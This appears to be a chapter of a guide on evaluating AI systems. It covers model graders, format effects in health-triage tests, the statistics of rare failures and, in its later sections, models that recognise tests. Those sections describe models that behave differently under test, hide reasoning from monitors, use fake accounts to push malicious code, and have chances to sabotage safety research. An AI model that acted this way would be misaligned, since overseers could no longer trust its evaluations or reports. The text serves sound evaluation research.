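A model grader is a language model that applies a scoring method in place of a person. *InclusionMed* ran each HealthBench Professional task eight times, which produced 4,200 scored responses per model, too many for physicians to mark.

To validate a model grader, experts score a sample of the answers it graded, without seeing the grader's decisions or knowing which system wrote each answer. The sample should include a random portion, to estimate overall error rates, and enough failures and borderline answers to reveal where the grader goes wrong. At least two experts should score each answer, because the grader can't be expected to agree with them more than they agree with each other.

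To check the grader against physicians, HealthBench includes more than 60,000 examples, each with a majority judgement from physicians on whether a response met a criterion. It measures agreement with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Each F1 score combines how often the grader is right when it assigns that label with the share of true cases it finds. If physicians marked 80% of the criteria as met, a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 80% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 0.44. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1, the original grader, agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other.

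High agreement can still produce a badly wrong failure rate. Suppose an assistant fails in 4% of emergencies, and the grader catches 90% of those failures but also marks 5% of good answers as failures. It will report a failure rate of 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.05, or 8.4%, despite agreeing with the experts on about 95% of answers. Kappa, at 0.56, gives more warning of the problem. The evaluator can correct the reported rate using the grader's two error rates:

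true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.084 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.04

The correction works only if the error rates come from answers similar to those in the test. The evaluator should therefore calculate these rates separately for each tested model and format, and again after changing the grader or its instructions.

Changing the grader can also make scores hard to compare with published ones. Inspect Evals tried three inexpensive graders on the physician-labelled examples and found no significant difference between them. But when one of the three, GPT-4o mini, graded the answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20.5% on the hard version of HealthBench, compared with 2% in the original paper, and o3 scored 50.5% on the standard version, compared with 60%. These reruns used only 250 conversations, so the choice of conversations may explain some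 of the differences.

Smaller projects often validate their graders with very few people. Mansouri and colleagues had one physician and one nurse rate their simulated conversations. The two agreed well, at 0.80 or higher on every dimension, and a model grader's ratings closely tracked theirs. But two raters are too few to show how much clinicians in general would disagree.

### The ChatGPT Health vignettes in several formats

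The two studies in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' replication tested general-purpose models through developers' APIs. They did not test the ChatGPT Health product, which was unavailable in the researchers' region.

The first study used 17 new scenarios, which language models had written under a physician's direction. Five models were right 63.6% of the time with an exam-style prompt and 70.1% with patient-style messages and free-text answers. The study also included the repeated asthma test, in which three of the models scored 0–24% when answering with a letter and 100% when answering in free text. The title of the paper's first version, published in March 2026, stated a strong conclusion from these results, *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*.

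The second study tested six models on the 60 original vignettes and found an effect in the opposite direction. A physician checked the patient-style rewrites, which kept every clinical fact. The last column covers the four vignettes behind the original 51.6% figure, two about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis.

| Message | Answer | Accuracy, all vignettes | Under-triage, four emergencies |
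|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, answer instructions removed | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style rewrite | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style rewrite | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Removing the answer instructions hardly changed overall accuracy but doubled under-triage in the emergencies. Many free-text answers were conditional, such as advice to be seen today but to go to the emergency department if a ketone test was high. By a keyword count, more urgent care depended on missing information in 60% of all free-text answers, and 37% included a question for the patient. Two model graders assigned each answer one of four levels, under instructions to score the main recommendation and disregard the contingencies.

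Fraile Navarro and colleagues give three reasons why the studies differ. Some of the first study's patient-style messages left out measurements, while the second study kept all the facts. The first study also removed several instructions at once, so it couldn't isolate the effect of any one. Finally, graders had to score the free-text answers, whereas letter answers could be read directly, and the second study showed how much grading could affect the result. In the latest version of their paper, they withdraw the general claim that natural conversation improves triage and use a more cautious title.

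The effect also varies with the vignette. GPT-5.2, which usually failed the new asthma case when it had to choose a letter, recommended emergency care in all 16 variants of the original symptoms-only asthma case, which also required a letter. Claude Opus 4.6 was always right on the new case but recommended emergency care in only 7 of the 16 original variants. Format does not explain every failure. On the original symptoms-only ketoacidosis vignette, where the answer format was the same throughout, Opus recommended emergency care in all eight variants without a minimising remark but in only one of the eight with it.

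A physician on the team audited a small sample of free-text answers, weighted towards difficult cases. In a follow-up on 15 contested answers, the physician always agreed with at least one grader about what the model had advised. But the care the physician thought was right fell within the benchmark's accepted range in fewer than half of those cases, so the disagreement was mostly about medicine rather than about how to read the answers. The physician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe, and disagreed with the benchmark's label that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department immediately. This label matters because most of ChatGPT Health's emergency under-triage involved asthma. One auditor's opinion is not enough to overturn the agreement of three physicians, but it is a good reason to ask more clinicians who have no connection to either study.

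The researchers collected new answers for each format instead of rescoring the same ones, so they cannot separate a change in the model's advice from a change in how that advice was scored. At one point they write that the clinical content stays the same across formats, but their data can't establish this. The formats also differed in that the original prompt required an explanation and the letter-only format banned it. The researchers conclude that measured accuracy depends on format, and they no longer claim that format rather than ability causes the failures.

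The results also don't show how ChatGPT Health would have performed in free text. To compare it with the six models, Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend using its answers to the same four prompts rather than the 51.6% figure from all 64 variants. One of those four answers was an under-triage.

Evaluators should therefore present the same clinical content in several formats and report the spread. For these six models, a fair summary is that emergency under-triage ranged from 17% to 50% across four formats. Evaluators should use the result from the format closest to the intended use as the main figure and list the other results beside it.

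Scoring the same free-text answers under more than one rule would help show how much of a result comes from the advice and how much from the scoring rule. For example, if clinicians decided that the same-day care these answers advised was adequate, the 50% emergency under-triage rate would fall to zero.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider the most important missing experiment to be a scripted conversation. The evaluator would write the patient's replies in advance, let the model ask its questions, and score only its final recommendation. A model that asked for a ketone reading would receive one before making its recommendation.

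## Deciding how many tests are enough

An assistant that passes 100 tests in a row may be nearly perfect, but one that fails in 2% of conversations would also pass all 100 about 13% of the time. The more tests an evaluator runs, the less likely a flawed assistant is to pass them all by luck.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of real situations, and an evaluator draws *n* of those situations independently and at random. The chance that the system passes every test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

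(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 passes and no failures, the bound is about 1%. A bound of 1 in 1,000 needs 2,995 passes.

One failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*. An evaluator who sees one failure in 2,995 tests can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 630, and would have needed about 4,740 tests to claim 1 in 1,000. Adding tests after a failure until the bound looks acceptable invalidates the 95% confidence level, so the plan should set the number of tests and permitted failures before testing begins.

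The example claim for a health assistant used two-sided 95% intervals, which are slightly stricter than one-sided ones. If there are no failures in *n* cases, the upper end of the interval is about 3.7/*n*. Meeting the 5% limit for missed emergencies would take 72 cases without a failure, and meeting the 15% limit for each condition would take 23 such cases of that condition.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good products. An assistant that misses 2% of emergencies is well within the 5% limit, but it would handle 72 cases without a miss only 23% of the time. With 500 cases, the evaluator could allow up to 15 misses and still enforce the limit, and the same assistant would pass about 95% of the time.

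All these numbers depend on three assumptions:

- **The tests are independent.** Rewording one case 300 times does not produce 300 tests.
- **The cases represent real use.** If the evaluator draws only textbook emergencies, the bound applies only to textbook emergencies.
- **The system stays the same.** An update restarts the count, and a system that behaves differently under test breaks the assumption without any update.

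The scoring matters too. If a grader catches only 90% of failures, the bound after a clean run rises from 3/*n* to about 3.3/*n*.

### Rare and catastrophic failures

The required number of tests grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this rule to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

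Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same calculation gives about 3.9 million miles. Large fleets can eventually cover the longer distance, but they do so while already carrying passengers.

Aviation engineers had faced a more extreme version of the problem, because some aircraft software must have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated that one copy of such a system would run for about 1.14 million years on average before failing. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would still take 114 years to produce a failure.

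Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around this. The first is to fix each bug as it is found and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to below 0.001 as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The second is to run several separately written programs and combine their outputs by vote. The calculated failure probability is then very low, but only if the programs fail independently, and showing that they do requires just as much testing.

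The objection that testing takes too long is weaker for chatbots. Butler and Finelli's figure of 1.14 million years is for a system that receives ten inputs a second. For a system that receives one input a day, with tests taking a tenth of a second, they calculated 1.3 years. A health assistant is closer to this slower system, since each person consults it only occasionally and an evaluator can run thousands of conversations at once. A large developer could run three million test conversations, enough for a bound of one in a million on the failure rate.

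Scoring those conversations is much harder. If a model grader wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, it will produce about 3,000 false alarms in three million tests, and physicians will have to check every flagged answer to find perhaps three real failures. The evaluator would also need three million different situations.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion about the limits of testing. One of their arguments assumes an observer who initially considers every failure rate equally likely. After a system passes *n* tests, this observer should put the chance that it passes the next *n* at (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or about one half. A system would therefore need a record of about a billion failure-free hours to have even a one-half chance of running for another billion without failure.

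According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the engineering standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for safety-critical software but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is difficult.

### What earlier evidence can add

Evaluators usually have some belief about the failure rate before testing, and Bayesian methods combine this prior with the test results. The answer can depend heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a detailed one for a new system. Conservative Bayesian methods therefore require only a limited statement of prior belief and assume the worst about everything else.

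Suppose other evidence makes an evaluator 90% confident that an assistant's failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and the claim to establish is 1 in 1,000. The most pessimistic reading is that the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 if the belief is right, and only just above 1 in 1,000 if it is wrong, where tests have the most trouble exposing a bad system. Let *c* be the prior confidence. After *n* passes, the confidence in the claim is at least

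*c* × 0.9999ⁿ / (*c* × 0.9999ⁿ + (1 − *c*) × 0.999ⁿ)

With *c* at 90%, this approach reaches 95% confidence after 830 passes instead of 2,995. With *c* at 50%, it takes 3,270 passes, so a weak prior doesn't reduce the number of tests needed. The two approaches define confidence differently, but the comparison shows how much the result depends on the prior.

The prior must also be about a failure rate lower than the one claimed. A belief about a rate of 1 in 10,000 cannot by itself support a claim of 1 in 100,000, no matter how many tests follow.

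The supporting evidence has to come from outside the tests, or the evaluator counts the same passes twice. For conventional software, it can come from mathematical proofs and design reviews. For an AI product, it might come from a separately tested filter, limits on what the product can do, white-box study of the model or the service record of an earlier version. A service record is weaker evidence after retraining, which can change behaviour unintentionally. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining kinds of evidence helped, but not enough to reach the most extreme targets.

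### Why 64 responses can be worth three

AI evaluators break the assumption of independence more often than any other. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the system under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. If all 64 responses were independent, the combined under-triage rate of 51.6% would have a 95% interval of about 39% to 64%.

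But the responses within each scenario resemble one another. Once a reader knows that a response concerns asthma, the result is fairly predictable. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance, from 0 when responses to the same scenario are no more alike than any others to 1 when they are identical. Here it is about 0.67. With *m* responses per scenario and a correlation of *r*, the effective sample size is

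total responses / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*) = 64 / (1 + 31 × 0.67) ≈ 2.9

The 64 responses therefore carry about as much information about such emergencies in general as three independent responses would. The corrected interval is more than four times as wide and extends past both ends of the scale. Two scenarios are too few to estimate the correlation well, but even a correlation of 0.3 would leave an effective sample of only six.

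The same 64 responses could have told the researchers much more if they had covered more scenarios:

| Scenarios | Responses to each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 16 | 4 | 21 |
| 32 | 2 | 38 |
| 64 | 1 | 64 |

With two scenarios, even a million responses to each would give an effective sample size of only 3.0. The 32 responses are still useful for estimating the failure rate on the asthma case alone, which they place between about 72% and 95%.

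*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions.

### What repeats are for

Repeating a question measures how much a system's answer to it varies. This variation can be large enough to reverse a comparison. The paper *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for analysing evaluations, notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

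*ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models ten times on each of 45 vignettes, for 7,200 assessments. Taking the least urgent of several answers improved accuracy by 4 percentage points. That rule would be a poor choice for emergencies, because a single reassuring answer would override all the others.

Repeating a test can also expose failures that a single run would almost always miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once.

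Repeating a prompt, even 10,000 times, tests only one wording of the request. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the paraphrase most likely to produce one. Evaluators should therefore reserve heavy repetition for cases where a single bad answer would be serious.

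### Error bars for small test sets

Most published error bars extend 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) on either side of the observed rate *p*, where *n* is the number of test questions. This formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of large samples approximately follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed that it works badly for small test sets. In simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

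The formula fails most obviously when a system passes everything, since the interval then has no width at all. These are the 95% intervals for a failure rate measured with 20 independent tests:

| Method | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 0% to 0% | −4.6% to 14.6% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 0.1% to 16.1% | 1.2% to 23.8% |

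Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval. The exact interval is usually wider than necessary, which may be acceptable for a safety claim. None of the four intervals corrects for clustering, and the standard correction also produced unreliable intervals in their small-sample simulations. They suggest a Bayesian model that gives each group of related questions its own difficulty.

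### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Developers can avoid writing millions of scenarios by reusing real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with earlier OpenAI models, removed the final reply and had a new model write another. They then measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred and compared these rates with those they measured after release.

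The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, which was too low by a factor of 21, was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. Across all 20 categories, the method did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. But it did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, where a forecast is most useful.

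If about 700,000 samples showed no failures of one known kind, the upper bound on its rate would be about 1 in 230,000. For new kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues claimed a weaker bound of 1 in 35,000, because they assumed their audit would notice a new kind only after ten occurrences and allowed for up to ten kinds. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

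Importance sampling, the weighting used for the cut-in tests, can also estimate the probability of rarer failures. Angell and colleagues applied it to a model's answers. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then weighted each answer by how probable it was under the original model. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, but the method requires access to the model's weights.

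*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model's response crosses an extreme threshold, using only prompts and responses. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme responses, generates variations on them and repeats. If a tenth of the prompts are kept in each of three rounds and half of the final set crosses the threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000. The researchers studied excessively long answers from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using as few as 200 evaluations. The prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, so the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

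In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each test query's probability of producing a harmful answer, then use the ten highest to project how the maximum will grow as the number of queries increases. In their model, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by a constant factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The base-10 logarithm has gone from −6 to −4, so the factor is two-thirds. If that factor holds, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

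When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their test sizes, forecasts of the riskiest query's probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specified harmful answer, using token probabilities that a black-box evaluator may not have. Estimating the probabilities by repeated sampling took at least 100 answers per query.

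The forecasts also assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may use it in new settings. A larger sample of old queries would not correct for either change.

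## Testing systems that may recognise a test

Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected when a car was being tested in an emissions laboratory. In the official test, a technician drives the car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds, so the wheels turn but the steering wheel stays still. The software checked the steering, speed, running time and air pressure. When these matched the test, it ran the full emission controls. On the road it cut the controls back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

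Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by fitting portable analysers to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen exceeded the emissions limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times, although both models had passed in the laboratory. The laboratory measurements were accurate for laboratory conditions, so the cars would have passed again if the test had been repeated.

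Clinicians who know someone is observing them may also change their practice, for example by taking a fuller history than usual. Some studies therefore use unannounced standardised patients. The clinicians agree in advance that an actor may visit at some point, and the actor then books an appointment like anyone else. Researchers can ask afterwards whether the clinician suspected a particular patient, and separately analyse any visits where the clinician did.

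Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that recognised the test, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training data includes benchmarks and descriptions of evaluations.

### When the trigger is missing from the tests

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculated how far such a system can mislead an evaluator by comparing a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically unless the input contains a trigger. The trigger is rare in tests but common in use. Snow could be the trigger for a car tested mostly in dry weather and sold to someone in the mountains.

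Suppose each test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing the trigger. The chance that 1,000 independent tests all miss it is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. If they all miss it, the two models produce the same results, so no analysis of those results can tell them apart.

Now suppose that 20% of real situations contain the trigger, and that the unsafe model fails in all of them while the safe model never fails. The true failure rates are 0% and 20%, so any estimate must be well away from at least one of them. In Srivastava's notation, *ε* is the chance of the trigger in a test, *δ* its chance in use, *L* the difference it makes to the average loss, and *m* the number of tests. For at least one of the two models, the expected error of any estimate is at least

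(*δL*/4) × (1 − *ε*)ᵐ = (0.20 × 1/4) × 0.905 ≈ 0.045

or 4.5 percentage points. This bound is cautious. Whatever estimate the evaluator gives, its distances from 0% and 20% add up to at least 20 points and so average at least 10. Counting that average in the 90% of cases where the tests miss the trigger gives a bound of 9 points.

By the zero-failure rule, 1,000 passes still support a claim that the failure rate under test conditions is below about 0.3%. That claim is true of both models, but it is little evidence about the 20%. An evaluator would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of encountering the trigger at least once.

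The proof assumes that the evaluator draws tests independently, cannot sample from real use, and sees no difference between the models when the trigger is absent. Srivastava also considers an evaluator who uses earlier results to choose each test, and in that case places the triggers at random so that every test has the same small chance of hitting one. But the triggers are then, on average, just as rare in real use, and the bound shrinks to about 0.002 percentage points in this example. To keep the trigger common in use but hidden from an adaptive evaluator, Srivastava needs a cryptographic construction in which the deployment environment holds a secret key. The protection fails if the evaluator can compute the underlying function in the forward direction, even without the key.

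These worst-case results prove that some possible models would defeat black-box testing, but they don't show how many real models are like that. A real model that recognises tests may also reveal this by saying that it may be in a test, or by misbehaving slightly in scenarios that are only partly convincing. If the trigger is that a situation looks real, evaluators can also increase *ε* by making their scenarios more realistic. If *ε* rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the chance that 1,000 tests all miss the trigger falls from 90% to about 0.004%.

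### Recognising a test

To measure how well a model recognises tests, evaluators show it transcripts from tests and from real use and ask which are which. They need the transcripts from real use because a model that called everything a test would otherwise get a perfect score.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether 37 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters could tell tests from real conversations. Their score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5. Twenty-four models beat chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in earlier research. Larger models did only slightly better, but instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised scores by between 0.05 and 0.17.

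Much of this ability came from recognising format. When prompts separated a benchmark's style from its purpose, the best score fell to 0.622, and one Gemma model dropped from 0.676 to 0.508. This result is mildly encouraging because evaluators can change a test's format fairly easily.

Leading commercial models are probably better at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the US policy institute IAPS, cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor.

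### Saying so

Evaluators can also count how often a model says, without being asked, that it may be in a test. Usually another model searches for such remarks in the replies and in the chain of thought, the working text a model writes before answering. Opus 4.6 disclosed awareness of being tested in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11% for its predecessor, even though it was better at identifying tests. An evaluator who relied on this count alone would have wrongly concluded that the newer model was less likely to recognise a test.

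In December 2026 AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which describes its tests on unreleased models. In 96% of runs of one of these tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The model didn't necessarily conclude in those runs that it was being tested. The figure also comes from a single test, so it doesn't show how often the model has such thoughts in ordinary use.

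A low rate would not be very reassuring either, because models can increasingly do without written reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without showing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models solved this way would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them that a monitor was watching.

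Some signs that a model recognises a test are internal, so a black-box evaluator cannot see them. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic research that found such signs in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

### Acting on it

The most direct way to test whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is to alter that awareness while keeping the task the same. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe such experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour, and adding reasoning about being evaluated reduced it. Training against such misbehaviour had also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from recognising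 the tests.

Results on open models are less clear. Nayan and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 35 models under several framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real. The paper presents benchmark scores as optimistic upper bounds on safety, but this comparison gives little support for that, since the models were at least as cautious when told the request was real as when told about a grader. However, the models may not have believed that the request was real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model, Qwen2-7B, but only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing showed a significant effect.

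The different tests of awareness were also only weakly correlated with each other, and just one of the 15 correlations was significant. A model's score for recognising tests is therefore a poor predictor of how it will behave outside them.

Models can also behave worse when they believe they are being tested. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people, so its belief in a test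 can't be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. This seems right, since a model that wrongly dismisses real people as simulated is dangerous for that reason alone.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in this investigation, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being evaluated.

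Developers could help by reporting how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the system card, or published safety report, for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge found that internal awareness of a test was connected to something the model chose to do, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But according to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers need that estimate to adjust the other safety results.

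Vishwarupe and colleagues define the missing quantity as the rate of a behaviour in test-like contexts minus its rate in contexts that resemble real use. An average over both kinds of context hides this difference. A model that always misbehaves in one kind and never in the other has the same 50% average as a model that misbehaves half the time in both. In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer claims that it schemes at most 10% of the time in use. If testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the true rate in use is 25% and the claim is false. The tests would still support a claim that the model can scheme, because it schemed in some of them.

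### Simulating deployment with real conversations

Evaluators can estimate this difference only with test situations that closely resemble real use. OpenAI can draw these from its users' conversations. In the simulation that Williams and colleagues published in July 2026, described earlier, an unreleased model writes new replies to a random sample of these conversations. The researchers search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, then finalise the grading instructions and record the predicted rates before release.

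Evaluators rarely check those predictions against real traffic afterwards, but doing so shows them whether the test was any good. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the simulation had correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual tests were right 54% of the time.

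Errors in the predicted rates could come from changes in what users asked or from differences between how the simulation and the live product ran the model. To separate the two, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations taken from its own release. Differences in how the model ran caused most of the largest errors, including the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. With a perfect copy of the live product, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. Engineers can fix much of the error caused by running the model differently, but they cannot control what users will ask.

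The study also compared how much the conversations looked like tests to GPT-5.2. For the first row below, a separate copy of the model judged whether each transcript came from a test. The other rows count signs of awareness in the model's reasoning. "Metagaming" means reasoning about how the developer oversees or scores the model.

| Measure | Real traffic | Handcrafted tests |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript judged to be a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
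| Reasoning states that it is an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

All three rates for the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real traffic. The handcrafted tests were often recognisable as tests from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations that the model took for tests came from users who were informally trying out its abilities.

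This is strong evidence that real conversations remove most of the signs of a test, but it comes from an easier case than pre-release testing. GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. An unreleased model has to continue conversations containing an older model's replies, and it might notice that the style is not its own.

Outside evaluators can use the method with WildChat's public conversations, which date from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private traffic. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly showed which of two models would misbehave more, which is better than guessing but not reliable enough to settle a close decision.

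### What old traffic cannot contain

The simulation covers only some of what people already do with a chatbot. The main study excluded business customers, developers' own applications and conversations with attachments. It also generated only one reply per conversation, so it can miss problems that build up over several turns. Some of its graders rely on the model's written reasoning to identify deception, so they would miss deception if the model left its intentions out of that reasoning.

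Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files, websites and other systems that change. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to simulate the tools, drawing on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had worked with the company's coding agent. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Without these resources, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time.

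A more basic problem is that some of the most serious uses have no old sessions to replay, as when a developer plans to let a model run safety research on its own for the first time. Catastrophic failures too rare to appear in the sample pose the same problem. In both cases, someone has to write the test scenario.

### AISI's research sabotage tests

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, in scenarios where they worked as research assistants inside an AI company and had chances to sabotage safety research. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the task, whether the model was working on its own replacement, and whether it worked alone or with a user. They ran the scenarios with Petri, an open-source auditing program, in which a second model played the user and produced the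 results of the tested model's tool calls.

The standard version of Petri often produced implausible tools and obviously fake results, so the team studied how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, communicates with the company's servers, and copied its tools and instructions. To test the simulation, they ran ordinary tasks from their colleagues' use of Claude Code through it, then asked models to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. Most models did no better than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

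The models could still tell that they were being tested in the sabotage scenarios. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by the environment, such as a fake-looking file listing, from suspicion caused by the task. They had largely removed the first kind, but the second is harder to avoid because a request to reduce a model's instinct for self-preservation is unusual wherever it appears. If the model would be equally suspicious of the same request in real use, however, the test would still represent that use fairly well.

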